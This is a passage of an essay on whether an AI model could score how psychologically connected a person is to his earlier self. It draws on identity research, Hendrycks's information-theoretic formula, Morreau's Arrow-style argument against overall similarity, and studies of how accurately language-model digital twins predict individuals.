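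In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols then studied real changes by questioning family members of patients with three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. Relatives reported the greatest loss of identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia and the least in those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Across the three groups, moral change was the main predictor of whether the patient seemed to be a different person, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

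The families had known the patients for years, which gives their judgements an advantage over answers to invented stories. Their judgements fit the case of H.M., who lost his memories but kept his character. They would also support the Russian's wife if she thought that a man without his ideals was not quite the man she had made her promise to. But relatives who have had to put up with cruelty or indifference may say "he isn't the same person" partly because the relationship has collapsed. In Strohminger and Nichols's analysis, lost identity damages the relationship, but they questioned the families only once, so they could not establish which came first.

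The philosopher Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) raises another difficulty. Gage was a nineteenth-century American railway foreman whose character is said to have worsened after an iron rod went through his skull. Tobia gave some people a story in which such a man goes from kind to cruel, and gave others a version in which he goes from cruel to kind. People were more inclined to think he was no longer the same man when he had become cruel.

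This counts against treating such judgements as direct estimates of connectedness. A change from kind to cruel alters the same trait by the same amount as a change from cruel to kind. If people were judging only connectedness, the direction should make no difference. Something else, perhaps approval, must be affecting their answers.

Many people seem to believe that everyone is good deep down. If so, they may think that a cruel man who becomes kind has acted on something that was always in him, and so has lost less of himself than a kind man who becomes cruel. Their judgements would then be about connectedness after all, but they would depend on a belief about hidden goodness that the stories give no evidence for. An assistant would need to check that belief against the man's records. If the landowner was already secretly giving his servants money at thirty, his later generosity continues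 something he was already doing. Without evidence like that, calling the generosity his true self praises him but doesn't show that his earlier and later selves are connected.

Lay people are also poor judges of how much character changes. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the Big Five traits as changing less than health, income, self-esteem and nearly everything else. In the survey data used for comparison, the traits changed about as much as most of those characteristics, and often more. The question was about people in general, but someone who believes that character hardly changes may well overlook a change in her husband.

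People's judgements about which traits matter most are better evidence of which links they care about than of which links exist. Most people would put a husband's moral character before his taste in music, and that is relevant to whether his wife still owes him the loyalty she promised, though it does not settle the question. It gives no reason to think that a taste in music he has kept is not a link between his earlier and later selves.

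People also disagree about which changes are for the worse. The landowner's old student friends would call the loss of his socialism a corruption, as he himself did when he was young. His brother-in-law, who also owns estates, might say that he had come to his senses and was more himself than ever. An assistant that learned to score connectedness from such judgements would give the landowner a higher score from the same letters if the judgements came from landlords rather than socialists.

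## Whether the connections add up to one number

An assistant that has scored its user's memories, intentions and values has three numbers, but philosophers' proposed uses require one. Parfit's discount on the distant future depends on a degree of connectedness, and Pettigrew's formula requires a weight for each self. The obvious way to get one number is to count all the links together, which requires a way to tell where one link ends and the next begins.

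### Counting beliefs

Parfit's test for strong connectedness requires at least half the usual number of direct connections over a day. It is already hard to say what counts as one experience or one plan, and it is harder for beliefs, because people hold countless beliefs they never put into words. The landowner believes that his steward is younger than the Kremlin, though he has never thought about it. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* notes that many beliefs stay implicit until circumstances call for them, and that a person's values and dispositions then help shape the beliefs that emerge. If implicit beliefs count, there is no definite total to take half of.

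Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the landowner wrote down ten beliefs at twenty-five and still holds five of them, so his score is 0.5. He still believes that the estate is well run. If the assistant divides that belief into eleven claims about the fields, the mill, the accounts and so on, he has kept 15 beliefs out of 20 and scores 0.75. He no longer believes that private property is unjust. If the assistant instead divides that belief into eleven claims about rent, inheritance and the like, he has kept 5 out of 20 and scores 0.25.

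A theorem by Satosi Watanabe takes this to its extreme. As *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) explains, Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" implies that any two different things have the same number of predicates in common. The theorem treats every logical combination of features as a predicate. With only two features, being a socialist and being hot-tempered, there are four types of man and 16 predicates, one for each possible set of types. A hot-tempered socialist and a calm socialist share four of these:

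- being a socialist
- being a socialist or hot-tempered
- being a socialist or calm
- the trivial predicate that is true of everyone

A hot-tempered socialist and a calm man who is not a socialist also share four:

- being hot-tempered if and only if one is a socialist
- being a socialist or calm
- being hot-tempered or not a socialist
- the trivial predicate

By this count, a man who gave up socialism and became even-tempered would be as close to his younger self as a man who only became even-tempered. The article calls this absurd. The natural way to avoid this conclusion is to say that being a socialist is a real feature of a person and that being hot-tempered if and only if one is a socialist is not. But someone must then decide which features are real, which amounts to giving some a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero.

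An assistant could decide once what to count, then ask the person the same 200 questions at both ages. That would give a definite count. But if 60 of the questions are about land and five are about religion, land counts for twelve times as much as religion, whether or not anyone intended it.

The kinds of link also overlap. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* lists eight: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. It points out that a belief such as "God is my saviour" may partly consist of a tendency to feel guilty or powerless, and that an intention gets its importance from the belief and desire behind it. When the landowner stops caring about the peasants, he loses a value, an intention and several beliefs. An assistant that added up all eight kinds would count what may be a single change several times.

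The chapter doesn't treat all eight as equally important. In one example, someone acquires Winston Churchill's memories of the war but remains timid, indecisive and bored by politics, and the chapter concludes that very little of Churchill would have survived in that person. It ranks ordinary beliefs only just above memory, and dispositions higher, but it assigns no numbers and warns against "quantitative pseudo-precision". An assistant could use this ranking to decide which kind of link should count for more, but not how much more.

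### McMahan's psychological unity

In *The Ethics of Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2002) offers an alternative to counting connections. He argues that two things make it reasonable for someone to have a special concern for his own future. One is the physical and functional continuity of the parts of the brain that produce consciousness. The other is psychological unity, which depends on the proportion of a person's mental life that is sustained, how rich that mental life is, and how far the earlier and later mental states refer to one another.

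People who keep the same proportion of their mental states can still differ in richness and reference. A newborn who keeps all of her few mental states for a week and a novelist who keeps all of hers both have a proportion of 1, but the novelist has many more links to her earlier self. Reference is strong in the Russian's case. The young man signed the document because he was thinking about the man he might become, and the landowner he became looks back at the signing every time he asks his wife to revoke it. A man who held the same opinions at both ages but never thought about his past or future would have less unity in this respect.

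An assistant could perhaps judge the proportion without listing every link, as a forester can see that about half a wood has gone without counting the trees. But it would have to decide whether to measure the proportion against the earlier mental life or the later one. Suppose the young man's mental life contained 100 units, of which 60 survive, and the landowner's contains 300. Then 60 per cent of the earlier mental life has lasted, but only 20 per cent of the later one comes from it. The young man might care most about the first figure, since it measures how much of him is left. The landowner could cite the second as a reason why an old promise should not bind him.

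The overall number also depends on how the three parts are combined. If someone scores 0.8 for proportion, 0.9 for richness and 0.1 for reference, the average is 0.60 and the product is about 0.07. Multiplying makes sense if unity requires all three, and averaging makes sense if a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

### Hendrycks's formula

Information theory promises a common unit for every kind of link. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, uses it to work out what an AI that can be copied, paused or merged has reason to care about. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposes that such an AI should care about the wellbeing of everything that carries its identity pattern, in proportion to how much of the pattern each one carries. He applies the same theory to people. His measure of connectedness is

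$$c_u(i)=\frac{\phi_i(u)}{H(u)}$$

Here $u$ is the pattern, such as a person's memories, values and relationships, and $i$ is a carrier, anyone or anything that may hold some of it. $H(u)$ is the pattern's entropy, the number of bits of information in it. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and picking out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes ten bits. The mutual information between the pattern and a carrier is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other.

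The numerator, $\phi_i(u)$, is the carrier's Shapley share of this mutual information. In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit among people who produce something together. Each person's share is the average of what he adds when he arrives, taken over every order in which the group could arrive. If two people hold the same 12 bits, the first to arrive adds 12 and the second adds none, so each gets 6.

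If the pattern consists of independent pieces, the formula becomes simpler:

$$c_u(i)=\frac{H(X_1)/n(X_1)+H(X_2)/n(X_2)+\dots+H(X_k)/n(X_k)}{H(u)}$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_k$ are the pieces the carrier shares with the pattern. $H(X)$ is the size of piece $X$ in bits, and $n(X)$ is the number of carriers that currently hold it.

Suppose the young Russian's pattern contained 100 bits. At fifty, he still has 10 bits of memories that nobody else has. He has 12 bits of intentions, which his wife also holds because he told her his plans, and 24 bits of values, which two friends from his student days share. With these invented figures, his connectedness to the young man is

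$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{10}{1}+\frac{12}{2}+\frac{24}{3}\right)=0.24$$

His raw overlap with the young man, without dividing the credit, is 46 bits out of 100, or 0.46.

If both friends die, the landowner becomes the only holder of the values, so he gets credit for all 24 bits and his score rises to 0.40, although nothing about him has changed. If a million people adopted the same values instead, his credit for them would fall to almost nothing and his score would be 0.16. So a man who had spent his life successfully spreading the ideals of his youth would seem to have drifted away from them.

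This is a serious objection if the score is meant to measure psychological connectedness, because the deaths of two friends neither add nor remove links between the landowner and his younger self. An assistant that used the Shapley score would have to tell the landowner's wife that these deaths had made her husband more like the man to whom she made her promise.

This objection is much weaker against the formula's use in *Eigenism*. Hendrycks compares copies of an AI to copies of *Hamlet*. If only a thousand copies remained, destroying 999 would do little harm, but the play would be lost with the last one. He wants the carriers' shares to account for the whole pattern without double counting, so the last holder of a value should get more credit than one of three holders. The score measures how much of the pattern depends on a particular carrier. Hendrycks also accepts that better connectedness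 functions may exist, and says that penalising redundancy is not essential to his theory.

Correcting for baseline overlap also gives common values less credit, but only because they are weaker evidence of a link. Two deaths would hardly change the population average or any score that uses it.

An assistant would therefore do better to use the raw overlap of 0.46 for the landowner, although even that measures only resemblance. To satisfy the causal condition, the assistant would have to count only the bits that the landowner has because the young man had them.

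### What bits do and do not fix

Measuring beliefs in bits prevents rewording from inflating the total. Dividing "the estate is well run" into eleven claims adds information only if the claims contain something that the original did not. But the number of bits depends on which probabilities are used. To calculate how much information the young man's socialism contained, the assistant has to estimate how likely he was to be a socialist, and the estimate depends on whether it compares him with St Petersburg students or provincial landlords.

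The simplified formula also assumes that the pieces are independent, but a person's values and intentions are not. Someone who believes in equality is more likely than others to plan to give away his land. If 12 bits of intentions and 24 bits of values share 6 bits, together they contain 30 bits, but the formula gives 36.

A larger problem is that bits do not measure importance. Whether the young man meant to give his land away is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit. Eight guests at a dinner he gave that year could have been seated in 40,320 orders, so if all were equally likely, the actual order carries about 15.3 bits. A landowner who remembered the seating but had lost the intention would therefore score higher than one for whom the reverse was true.

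Hendrycks discusses a related problem in an appendix. Television static has more entropy than an orderly photograph, so an AI with a randomly scrambled neural network could seem to contain a lot of information. He suggests replacing entropy with effective complexity, which measures only regularities. That might remove the seating order, but it would not show that a lifelong commitment to equality matters more than a lifelong habit of taking tea at four.

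### Hendrycks's estimates

*Eigenism* also tries to put numbers on connectedness for a representative person, using three models.

The evidence-weighted model starts with the ways people come to share a pattern, such as conversations, household life, joint projects and common culture. It weights each by the time spent on it, counts older contact less, counts private information more than generic information, and divides the result among the carriers.

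The latent layer model treats the pattern as a set of layers, such as private memory, the history of a particular relationship and cultural background. Nobody knows how large each layer is, so the model sets limits on the sizes and uses the centre of the range of solutions they allow.

The simplest model, lifecycle attention, divides a typical life into phases and settings and splits the time spent in each among the people who were there.

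These are some of the results from the evidence-weighted model:

| Carrier | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Companion AI, assuming it is sentient | 0.070 |
| Each parent | 0.026 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Each colleague | 0.0026 |
| Each stranger from the same culture | $7.5\times10^{-12}$ |

Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says the hours and decay rates behind them are informed guesses. He thinks the exercise shows that the framework gives a coherent picture that fits everyday moral intuition. That gives the framework some support, but part of the fit comes from the assumptions, because the limits in the latent layer model include rankings of some of the carriers.

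More importantly for the landowner, the table compares different carriers at one time. It shows how much of a woman's present pattern her husband and colleagues hold, not how much of it she will hold in 25 years. Hendrycks expects connectedness to decline as information degrades, but the table gives no figure for that decline. The woman's own score in the first row, 0.577, is below 1 because some of the credit is assigned to the other carriers. It doesn't mean that she is only 58 per cent connected to herself as she is now, which would be a strange result for any measure of psychological connectedness.

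### How weights can reverse a ranking

A simpler approach is to score each kind of link separately and take a weighted average. Suppose that two people, A and B, have these scores for their connectedness to themselves 25 years ago:

| | Memory | Intention | Values | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

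With values, memory and intention weighted equally, at about 0.333 each, B is slightly more connected to the past than A. A small change in the weights can reverse that order. If memory and intention share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once the weight on values exceeds about 0.385, and A is well ahead when it reaches 0.6.

Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. Ordinary people's judgements about who is still the same person would favour the second set, though they may partly reflect approval. The young Russian would have put nearly all the weight on values, whereas a follower of Locke would put it on memory, and the order of importance in *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* fits many sets of numbers. Ru similarly holds that when people judge a changed AI companion, one kind of evidence may compensate for another or conflict with it, and that existing research supplies no fixed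 hierarchy of weights.

### Morreau's argument

Some philosophers doubt that there are any correct weights to find. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argues that things can be more or less alike in particular respects, but that there is no good way to combine those similarities into a measure of overall similarity. His argument adapts economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting. Morreau had personal identity in mind before his 2010 paper. The announcement of a talk he gave in Amsterdam, ILLC's *Comparative Similarity* (2008), begins with the theory that, of several future people, the one most like you overall is you.

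In the Russian's case, the candidates are later stages of one man, say at 35, 45 and 55, and the assistant wants to rank them by how connected they are to him at 25. Memory, intention and values each rank the three stages, much as three voters would rank three candidates. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are at least three stages to compare and a finite number of respects in which to compare them.
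2. The respects can rank the stages in any combination of ways.
3. The overall ranking is transitive, and it is complete, meaning that of any two stages, one is at least as connected as the other.
4. If one stage is at least as connected as another in every respect, it is at least as connected overall.
5. How two stages compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect.
6. By Arrow's theorem, if all of this is true, one respect is a dictator: whenever one stage is ahead of another in that respect, it is at least as connected overall, whatever the other respects show.
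7. No respect should be a dictator.
8. So no overall ranking meets all these conditions.

Ranking the stages by majority does not avoid the conclusion. Suppose the assistant ranks one stage above another if the first is more connected in at least two of the three respects. For memory, the order from most to least connected is 35, 45, 55. For intention, it is 45, 55, 35, perhaps because he returned to some old plans in middle age. For values, it is 55, 35, 45. Then 35 ranks above 45 on memory and values, 45 ranks above 55 on memory and intention, and 55 ranks above 35 on intention and values. Each stage ranks below another, so the ranking is circular and breaks the third condition.

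The assistant could break the circle by always comparing values first and using the other respects only to settle ties, which would make values a dictator. The young Russian might welcome this at first, since he called his ideals essential. But suppose one man of fifty kept his ideals almost perfectly and lost everything else, while another kept them very slightly less well and lost nothing else. Under this rule, the first man would count as more closely connected to his earlier self, and it is hard to believe that even the young Russian would agree. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (Kroedel and Huber, 2013) gives a comic example of the same problem. If noses were the dictator, Joe Bloggs would be more like Caesar overall than Pompey is, just because his nose is more like Caesar's.

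One might instead question the second condition, which Kroedel and Huber say Morreau uses in his proof without stating it. Memory, intention and values are not fully independent, since a person who gives up his ideals usually gives up the plans that came from them. But this tendency has exceptions, so it rules nothing out. Some people continue with plans after losing the motive for them, and an assistant needs a rule that can handle such people.

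### What the scores have to mean

The fifth condition is easier to challenge because it lets the assistant use the fact that the man at 45 remembers more than the man at 55, but not how much more. Whether the scores contain information about how much more depends on the kind of scale they are on.

An ordinal scale records only order. If A's memory score is 0.2 and B's is 0.6, we know only that B has kept more, so scores of 0.5 and 0.6 would describe them equally well. Averaging such scores is therefore meaningless. Replacing A's 0.2 with 0.5 raises A's equally weighted average from 0.53 to 0.63, which puts A ahead of B, even though the order of their memory scores hasn't changed.

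An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also lets us compare differences, but its unit and zero are arbitrary. Any score $t$ can therefore be replaced by $at+b$, as long as $a$ is positive. A ratio scale, such as mass, has a real zero and only its unit is arbitrary, so $t$ can be replaced only by $at$.

Morreau shows that interval scales do not escape the argument if each respect has its own unit and zero. When the assistant compares just two people, it can always rescale one respect to make their difference in it arbitrarily large or small. For example, multiplying the memory scores by 0.25 and adding 0.45 turns 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.6. So for any pair, separate interval scales carry no more usable information than an order does, and one respect again becomes the dictator.

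A weighted sum therefore needs at least interval scales and a fixed conversion between their units. The weights have no meaning until the units are fixed. Suppose A's and B's scores for values, 0.9 and 0.5, came from profile correlations of 0.8 and 0, which the assistant rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. With equal weights, B leads by 0.57 to 0.53 if the rescaled scores are used, but A leads by 0.50 to 0.40 if the original correlations are used. Rescaling halved every difference in values, so "equal weights" gave values half as much influence as before.

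Ratio scales also allow the scores to be multiplied. Morreau leaves the case of ratio scales open because he assumes that similarity has no natural zero, but the share of memories someone has kept does seem to have one, which is keeping none. Multiplying gives A 0.09 and B 0.18. Changing the unit for memory would multiply both products by the same amount, so B would stay ahead. This rule has no dictator and needs no exchange rate between units.

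Multiplying the scores has its own problems. Someone with no retained memories would score zero however much of his character he kept, and the correlations used for values can be negative, so they have no suitable zero. Multiplying also still requires a choice of weights, which become exponents. With exponents of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, A is ahead again, by 0.59 to 0.54.

Using the result as a weight in a decision is more demanding than using it to rank people. In the calculation about the Russian's land, the assistant should favour the gift if the young man's weight is above 0.375. Adding 0.1 to everyone's score would not change any ranking, but it could change who gets the land. The assistant therefore needs a scale whose zero and unit are not arbitrary, with 0 meaning no connection and 1 meaning as much connection as possible.

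### Are there rates of exchange?

Kroedel and Huber accept that Morreau's argument holds for rankings but reject his conclusion. They represent similarity in each respect with a whole number, where 0 is the closest, and take a weighted sum. The economist Amartya Sen had suggested a similar way around Arrow's theorem in 1970, using how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

Their example is a university department that hired a researcher based only on publications. Alice, who got the job, had one book and forty articles. Brenda had forty articles and no book, and Charlotte had one book and no articles. Brenda's record is more like Alice's than Charlotte's is. If Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's record would be more like Alice's than Brenda's would. Ranking the two by how close they are to Alice on each measure gives the same result in both cases, because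 Brenda is always closer on articles and Charlotte on books. A weighted sum gives the right answer in both cases if a book counts as much as 3 to 39 articles.

So the theorem doesn't apply to richer scales, but those scales don't determine what the weights should be. Morreau doubts that there are any. He imagines that someone who resembles you gets slightly heavier, and asks how much closer to your temperature that person would have to be to restore the resemblance. He finds it hard to believe that there is an answer. He says vagueness isn't the explanation, because we can't even say whether it would take "only a little" or "quite a lot".

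Kroedel and Huber think we can compare differences in mass with differences in temperature. If a man who is much hotter than you gains a kilogram, he would have to cool only a little to stay as similar to you as before. If he gains a hundred kilograms, he would have to cool a great deal. One degree of cooling clearly doesn't make up for a hundred kilograms, but it is less clear that it doesn't make up for one. They argue that this difference in clarity is a sign of vagueness, like the vagueness about how many hairs it takes not to be bald. If the two were truly impossible to compare, they would be equally impossible to compare at any amounts.

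Their reply seems right about psychological connections, at least in extreme cases. Remembering one more dinner would not make up for losing every value a person had at twenty-five. In less extreme cases, it is often unclear whether gaining one connection would make up for losing another. If that is vagueness, there may still be facts about who is more connected in the clear cases, but it would be a mistake to expect a weight that is correct to two decimal places.

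People sometimes settle such questions by decision. Morreau gives the example of a car rebuilt with parts from the one James Dean crashed. Enthusiasts and their lawyers may agree on how many original parts it needs to count as the same car, but he denies that anyone could decide in this way whether some future person is you. An assistant has more freedom to settle its question by decision, because it is choosing how to weigh the wishes of two selves rather than deciding whether a man exists. Its principal could adopt a set of weights as a policy. But the young man would choose weights that favour values and the landowner might well choose others, so there also has to be a rule for which of them sets the policy.

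### Reporting less than one number

The assistant could avoid choosing weights by reporting the separate scores as a list, or vector. Suppose the landowner scores 0.8 for memory, 0.8 for intention and 0.1 for values. With equal weights, his average is 0.57, the same as B's, though B has kept about half of everything and the landowner has lost the one thing his younger self called essential. The vector shows this difference. Perrier and Bennett (2025) take a similar approach to AI agents based on language models in *Agent Identity Evals*. They measure identity with five separate scores, including how well an agent recalls earlier parts of a session and how fully it returns to its original state after a disturbance, because each gives a different view of whether it is still the same agent.

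If the assistant reports a vector, the wife must decide what the scores add up to. If she only wants to know which of two stages is more connected, the assistant can sometimes tell her without any weights, because one stage may score higher in every respect. Comparing stages this way gives a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For example, someone with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 is less connected than B whatever the weights, but A and B cannot be ranked without weights.

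Morreau accepts such comparisons but objects that they leave too many cases undecided. If the three scores varied independently and never tied, then for two people picked at random, one or the other would be ahead in all three only a quarter of the time. With eight kinds of link, one would be ahead in all eight less than 1 per cent of the time. In practice the scores probably tend to rise and fall together, which would leave fewer cases undecided.

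Partial agreement about the weights would fill some of the gaps in the ranking. A scores 0.4 higher than B on values, but 0.4 lower on memory and 0.1 lower on intention. Even if the principal agrees only that values deserve more than half the weight, that is enough to rank A as more connected than B, however the remaining weight is divided.

The assistant could also calculate the score for every set of weights that seems reasonable and report the range. If any weights are allowed, A's range is 0.2 to 0.9, which is too wide to tell us much. If each kind of link must get at least 0.2 of the weight, A's range is 0.40 to 0.68 and B's is 0.54 to 0.58. B's range is narrower because B's three scores are close together, so changing the weights has little effect.

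A wide range can still be enough to act on, just as the department's example works for any exchange rate between 3 and 39. If A were the landowner, the whole range of 0.40 to 0.68 would lie above the dividing line of 0.375, so the calculation would favour giving the land away under any of the permitted weights. If keeping the land were worth 10 to him instead of 6, the dividing line would be 0.5, which falls inside the range. The assistant would then have to report that the answer depends on the weights, and that putting more weight on values favours giving the land to the peasants.

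These ranges assume that the three scores are exact. If each of A's scores could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the range would widen to between 0.30 and 0.78, and even the first calculation would no longer be enough to decide who gets the land.

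## How accurately current models can estimate a person and detect change

Whether an error of 0.1 is realistic depends on whether the assistant is describing its principal at a single time or detecting how he has changed. To describe him, it must infer how he would answer questions that his records do not settle. To detect change, it needs two such descriptions that differ by more than error would explain. Researchers have tested the first task far more often, and a model can do it fairly well but still be poor at the second.

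### Describing a person at one time

Most of this research uses digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's data and answer questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours, and the researchers put the whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and the participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

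When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25 per cent of their answers. The twins matched 68.85 per cent, so they got about three in ten wrong. The widely quoted 85 per cent is the second figure divided by the first, which means the twins were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own second attempt.

The original 85 per cent came from interviews alone, but some later papers give 86 per cent. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, attribute the higher figure to twins built from both interviews and survey answers. A summary of a later version of the study by Park and colleagues gives 83 per cent for interviews, 82 per cent for surveys and 86 per cent for both.

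Much of that accuracy was possible without an interview. Twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale, and two hours of conversation raised the score by 0.14.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a revision titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. With interviews alone, the simulations matched 69.4 per cent of participants' answers, hardly more than in 2024. Adding survey answers raised this by about three points. In a subsample of 200 people, simulations with both kinds of data matched 73 per cent of answers, while the participants matched 80 per cent of their own.

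Digital twins given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time, but agreed 75 per cent of the time with a simulation given no information about the person. When the twins were also given interview and survey data, they agreed more often with the real person than with that simulation, so the extra data made them more like particular people.

Some of these results are encouraging for an assistant that has few records of a person. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But a random fifth of a broad interview still covers many subjects, while a young man's letters are mostly about whatever excites him.

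The twins did badly at predicting what people would do with money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, including one in which a player decides how much to share with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever data they had. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The landowner's assistant most needs to know whether he would give up wealth for others.

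### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is low

The largest test so far is less favourable than either version of Park's study. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers gave each participant's digital twin that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. A twin that is one point out on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants for each outcome.

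| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 that a model reached with no personal data. Accuracy and correlation across people differ because a model can score well on accuracy by knowing what people in general say. Suppose a quarter of landowners rate their concern for the poor at 4 out of 7, half rate it at 5 and a quarter at 6. A model that answered 5 for everybody would be off by half a point on average and score 0.92, although it could not tell one landowner from another. Knowing the typical answer does not raise the correlation, which depends only on whether the twins of landowners who care more than most also care more than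 most.

Correlation can also improve with little or no gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Digital twins built from demographics might both answer 3. Twins built from full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each. In one of the real studies, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

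The twins in these studies ran on GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found with any set-up was 0.232. Part of the shortfall arises because people's answers to a single new question are unreliable, so even a perfect twin would not reach a correlation of 1.

An assistant compares its principal with himself, so correlations across people may seem less relevant than the correlation between a digital twin's whole profile of answers and its owner's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both measures for newer models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. On a set of decision problems, profile correlations were medium to large, but most single-item correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

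Profile correlations are higher partly because people's profiles resemble one another. In Park's revision, twins given only demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with participants' Big Five traits, but predicting the sample mean for every participant gave the same average error. At twenty-five, the landowner stood out from other men of his class, and correlations across people measure how well a twin captures such differences.

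Zhang and Ma also found that twins and people could have similar trait scores even when the items contributed to those scores in different proportions, as they did for openness. If the young man filled in a questionnaire himself and a twin filled one in for him at fifty, an assistant comparing the two could mistake this difference for a change in him.

### Replacing people's answers with a twin's

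Wang and colleagues tested whether twins' answers could replace some of the human answers a study needs. The test used 12 experiments in which people answered one of two versions of a problem, along with released predictions from GPT-4.1-mini. In a framing experiment, where the versions describe the same options differently, the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect well. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave no information about who departed from the average.

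Across the experiments, the median of this correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would at best make a study as precise as one with about 7 per cent more participants. Researchers can use people's answers to correct a twin's average error, but this correction cannot add information about individuals that the twin's predictions lack.

These problems were chosen to reveal common reasoning errors, and people's answers to them may have little to do with their values. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of party hostility, where knowing a person's own party should help predict their answers, and tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B. Newer models and fuller descriptions of people improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

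### The reliability of a difference

Detecting change is harder than describing someone because subtracting one score from another removes much of what is real in both and keeps the error. If the scores have the same spread at both times and their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

$$r_D=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{11}+r_{22})-r_{12}}{1-r_{12}}$$

The symbols are the same as in the correction for measurement error. In the example there, the reliabilities were 0.80 and the retest correlation was 0.70. Two thirds of the variance in observed change was error, so the difference has a reliability of 0.10/0.30, or 0.33.

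This means that the assistant should estimate the real change in one person as only a third of the change it measures. Suppose the landowner's score for concern about the poor falls by 1.5 standard deviations, in a group whose average has not moved. The best estimate of his real fall is 0.5 standard deviations. If true changes and errors both follow a bell curve, there is a 95 per cent chance that the real change lies between a fall of 1.2 and a rise of 0.2, so the assistant could not rule out that he had become slightly more concerned.

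Averaging four questionnaires at each age would raise this reliability to 0.67. A longer interval also raises it, because people have more time to change by different amounts. If the retest correlation had fallen to 0.50 over 25 years, a single questionnaire at each age would give a reliability of 0.60. An assistant can therefore estimate how much the landowner changed between twenty-five and fifty more reliably than how much he has changed since last January.

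These figures assume that the man answered the questions himself, but an assistant might have to infer both sets of answers. A correlation of 0.20 between twins and people means that only about 4 per cent of the variation among the twins reflects variation among the people. If the rest were independent noise at each age, and people's real standing had changed as little as in the first example, about half of one per cent of the variation in inferred change would be real. An inferred score for a whole trait, built from relevant data, should be much more accurate than an inferred answer to a single new question, but that improvement starts from an accuracy far below a questionnaire's.

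The noise is unlikely to be independent, either. Peng and colleagues found that their full twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from those of the model with no personal data, and 0.252 away from the people's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an assistant fills the gaps in both the early and the late records with the same default answers, it will make the two selves look alike. Suppose the young man's and the landowner's real departures from the average are unrelated, and the model adds the same errors to both, with half as much variance as the real departures. The two estimated profiles would correlate at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, although the true correlation is zero.

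Subtracting the population average would not remove these shared errors. The assistant should also subtract the model's output when it is given no data about anyone, although this would leave any errors caused by the model's assumptions about men like him.

Telling a model the date may not help much. Zhang and Ma built twins from a dataset that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied whether the prompt gave the survey date and the events of the time. The accuracy of Gemma 4's twins stayed between 0.784 and 0.788. Checks showed that the models usually recognised the dates and events, but this information barely affected their answers for a particular person.

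### HorizonBench

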